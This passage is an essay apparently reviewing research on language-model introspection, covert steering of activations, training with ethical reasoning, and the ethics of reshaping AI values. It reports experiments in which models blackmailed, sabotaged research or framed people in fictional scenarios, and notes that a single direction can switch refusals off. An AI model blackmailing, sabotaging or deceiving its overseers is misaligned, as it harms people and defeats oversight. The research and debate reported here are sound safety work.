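An injected vector might make a model say "bread" without the model noticing anything, so Lindsey required it to report an injected thought before mentioning the word. Claude Opus 4.1 did this and named the right word on about 20% of trials, at the best layer and injection strength. When he injected nothing, Anthropic's released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials. Injecting the vectors also didn't make the model answer yes more often to unrelated questions.

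The 20% comes from trials in which the model had been told what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the inserted concept. Steering a model in secret would be more like this second test.

Lindsey also tested whether models confuse an inserted concept with what they read. He gave a model a sentence and added the vector for an unrelated word to its activations at the words of that sentence. In separate trials, he asked the model what word it was thinking about and asked it to copy out the sentence. The model passed if it named the inserted word and copied the sentence correctly. All the models did well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, though their performance fell substantially when he left out an instruction to answer immediately.

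Another of his experiments recalls Delgado's patient, who gave a sensible explanation for movements that an electrode had caused. Lindsey forced a model to answer with an irrelevant word, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually said it was an accident. But if he had added the word's vector to the activations before the forced answer, they said this less often, and Opus 4.1 sometimes made up a reason why the word had come to mind. So steering can interfere with how a model tells its own words from words that someone else has inserted.

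### Noticing something odd

Other researchers have since found similar abilities in models whose activations anyone can inspect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, inserted 821 concepts into two large models. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested six models that accept images, of which only Gemma-3-27B reliably named the concept. These are the highest rates at any layer for the first two models, and the rates at the chosen layer for Gemma:

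| Model | Tested by | Reported an inserted thought | Also named it correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 54% | 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 32% | 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma-3-27B, shown a blank image | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 45% | 35% | 3 of 972 |

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" about three-quarters of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. Gemma did better at naming concepts, but only when it had nothing to look at. When the image showed an unrelated object, its success rate fell from 35% to 3%. Doubling the strength of the insertion also raised the share of trials in which Gemma reported the inserted concept as something it could see, from 23% to 51%.

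In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object that noticing something unusual is not the same as noticing interference. In Lindsey's main experiment, the model's internal state was unusual on exactly the trials when he had altered it, so a model could pass just by noticing that something was odd. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept, but they left its activations alone. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported an injected thought on these trials too. Even when the researchers offered manipulation through the text as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably tell the two apart. The researchers had no access to the Claude model that Lindsey tested, which might do better. Lindsey's experiment with copied sentences doesn't settle this, because a model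 can copy a sentence correctly without knowing what made its state unusual.

A simpler objection to some of the results for small models is that inserting a concept may make them more inclined to answer yes to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested this and found that it fully explained the small models' apparent detections. The paper doesn't extend that explanation to large models. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of this bias in the models they tested, although at one setting Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

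*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies to Singh and colleagues that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection, provided that the anomaly is internal, the report depends on it, and the model isn't just outputting the inserted concept as a word. That may be right about introspection, but control also requires knowing what caused the anomaly. A woman who feels strange but can't tell whether she has been drugged or is reacting to bad news doesn't yet know what to resist.

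Models may also register insertions internally that their answers don't report. On trials when Lederman and Mahowald's models answered that they detected nothing, the odds of "yes" over "no" in the middle layers were often ten to a thousand times higher than without an insertion. Later layers then suppressed the "yes". *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that removing the directions in a model's activations that lead it to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%.

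Training can improve detection. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a model with only seven billion weights learned to name inserted concepts it had not met in training. But *A mechanistic study* cites evidence that detecting steering and resisting it are separate abilities. Steering can also weaken resistance. Mishra and colleagues mention work in which a single direction was enough to switch a model's refusals on or off. A model steered that way resembles the man with Parkinson's disease who saw nothing wrong while his stimulator was on.

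A model can refuse a prompt, although parts of the prompt, such as the order of its examples, can influence the model in ways it doesn't report. A model can't refuse ordinary fine-tuning, because the training program changes the weights even if the model objects to a document while reading it.

### An argument, a vector and a training set

Suppose a travel assistant recommends the coast road. A user could change its recommendation by typing that a landslide has blocked the road, and an engineer could change it by adding a vector that favours the mountain route. We can test whether each process is sensitive to reasons by changing the reason. If the user instead types that workers have repainted the coast road, a competent model should still recommend it. But the vector pushes the model towards the mountain route whatever has happened on the coast road.

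Not all prompts work like the news of the landslide. A model that obeys the instruction "always recommend the mountain road" is no more responsive to the state of the roads than the steered model. A steered model can also respond to reasons afterwards, as Tom did after a drug strengthened his sympathy. For example, if an engineer steers the assistant towards caution, it may warn people about the landslide but not about the paint.

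Training on explanations is harder to classify. Anthropic trains its models partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Claude should act and why. According to the document, its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving a model reasons adds anything to showing it the right actions.

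Researchers put models in fictional situations where they could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Then the researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. The amounts below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Amount | How often the model misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI doing the right thing in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
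| Examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics and values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with such reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

To get the examples with reasoning, the researchers added a description of Claude to its prompt, saying for instance that it opposes deception and is open about its uncertainty, and deleted it before training on the replies. Training on the advice worked with far less data, although the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. The model trained on the advice also behaved better in a broader set of tests. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

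These results show that including reasons in the training text can make a large difference, but not that training is sensitive to how good the reasons are. Kutasov and colleagues compared examples with different amounts of ethical reasoning, not examples with good and bad reasoning. Gradient descent makes the training text more probable, and it calculates the changes in the same way for a sound argument as for a bad one. A company could probably make a model ruthless by training it on eloquent defences of blackmail.

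A defender of the method could reply that people learn bad reasons too. Children have grown up believing elaborate justifications of slavery, and we don't conclude that all teaching is insensitive to reasons. A pupil can compare what her teacher says with the rest of what she knows, so a bad argument is often harder to teach. The same might be true of a model that has already learned a lot from other text. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same right actions, giving one copy sound reasons and the other equally fluent bad ones. If the sound reasons took less training to have an effect, or carried over to more situations, the training would be partly sensitive to reasons.

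The defender could also point out that Claude did much of the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the advice and rewrote each reply to fit the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. This makes the model less like the patients whose surgeon did all their thinking for them. But the researchers had chosen the constitution, so Claude was working out how to apply their conclusions without deciding whether to accept them.

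The stronger evidence for the method is how the resulting model behaves. A model that learns from advising others and then acts well in its own dilemma seems to have picked up something general that it can apply to new facts. So its later decisions may be sensitive to reasons even if the training that produced them mostly wasn't. But Kutasov and colleagues found that their models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Some of the training may have taught the models facts about a character called Claude without making them more like it.

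### Comparisons with brainwashing

Explicit moral comparisons between changing an AI's values and intervening in a brain are hard to find. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, make one with the story of Emma, a computer simulation of a human brain. The company that builds her wants her goals to suit its own. When she starts to believe that humans would be wrong to dominate AI systems, the company deletes the belief. Bradley and Saad call this "wrongful brainwashing" because such changes bypass her normal ways of forming beliefs and would generally be wrong if someone made them to a human. A footnote cites work on steering language models and on editing the facts stored in them.

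The company might try to get Emma's consent, but she couldn't have consented in advance to the process that made her willing to give it. Bradley and Saad argue that developers would need a strong justification for shaping Emma's values even if there were only a 1% chance that she had interests like a human's. They extend the argument to capable near-term successors of today's systems. They don't claim that shaping an AI's values is always unjustifiable, since an AI with bad values could be very dangerous. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023) briefly raises a similar worry, that changing an AI's preferences could violate its autonomy if it has morally significant states.

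The charge of brainwashing fits steering a finished language model better than it fits the model's original training. Emma already has a working mind when the company deletes her belief, so the deletion can bypass her normal process for revising beliefs. Similarly, a finished model may draw a conclusion from a user's evidence and then lose it when an engineer adds a steering vector. But original training gave the model nearly all its ways of responding to evidence, so that training had no established process to bypass. It is more like upbringing, although no parent can calculate which connections in a child's brain to change.
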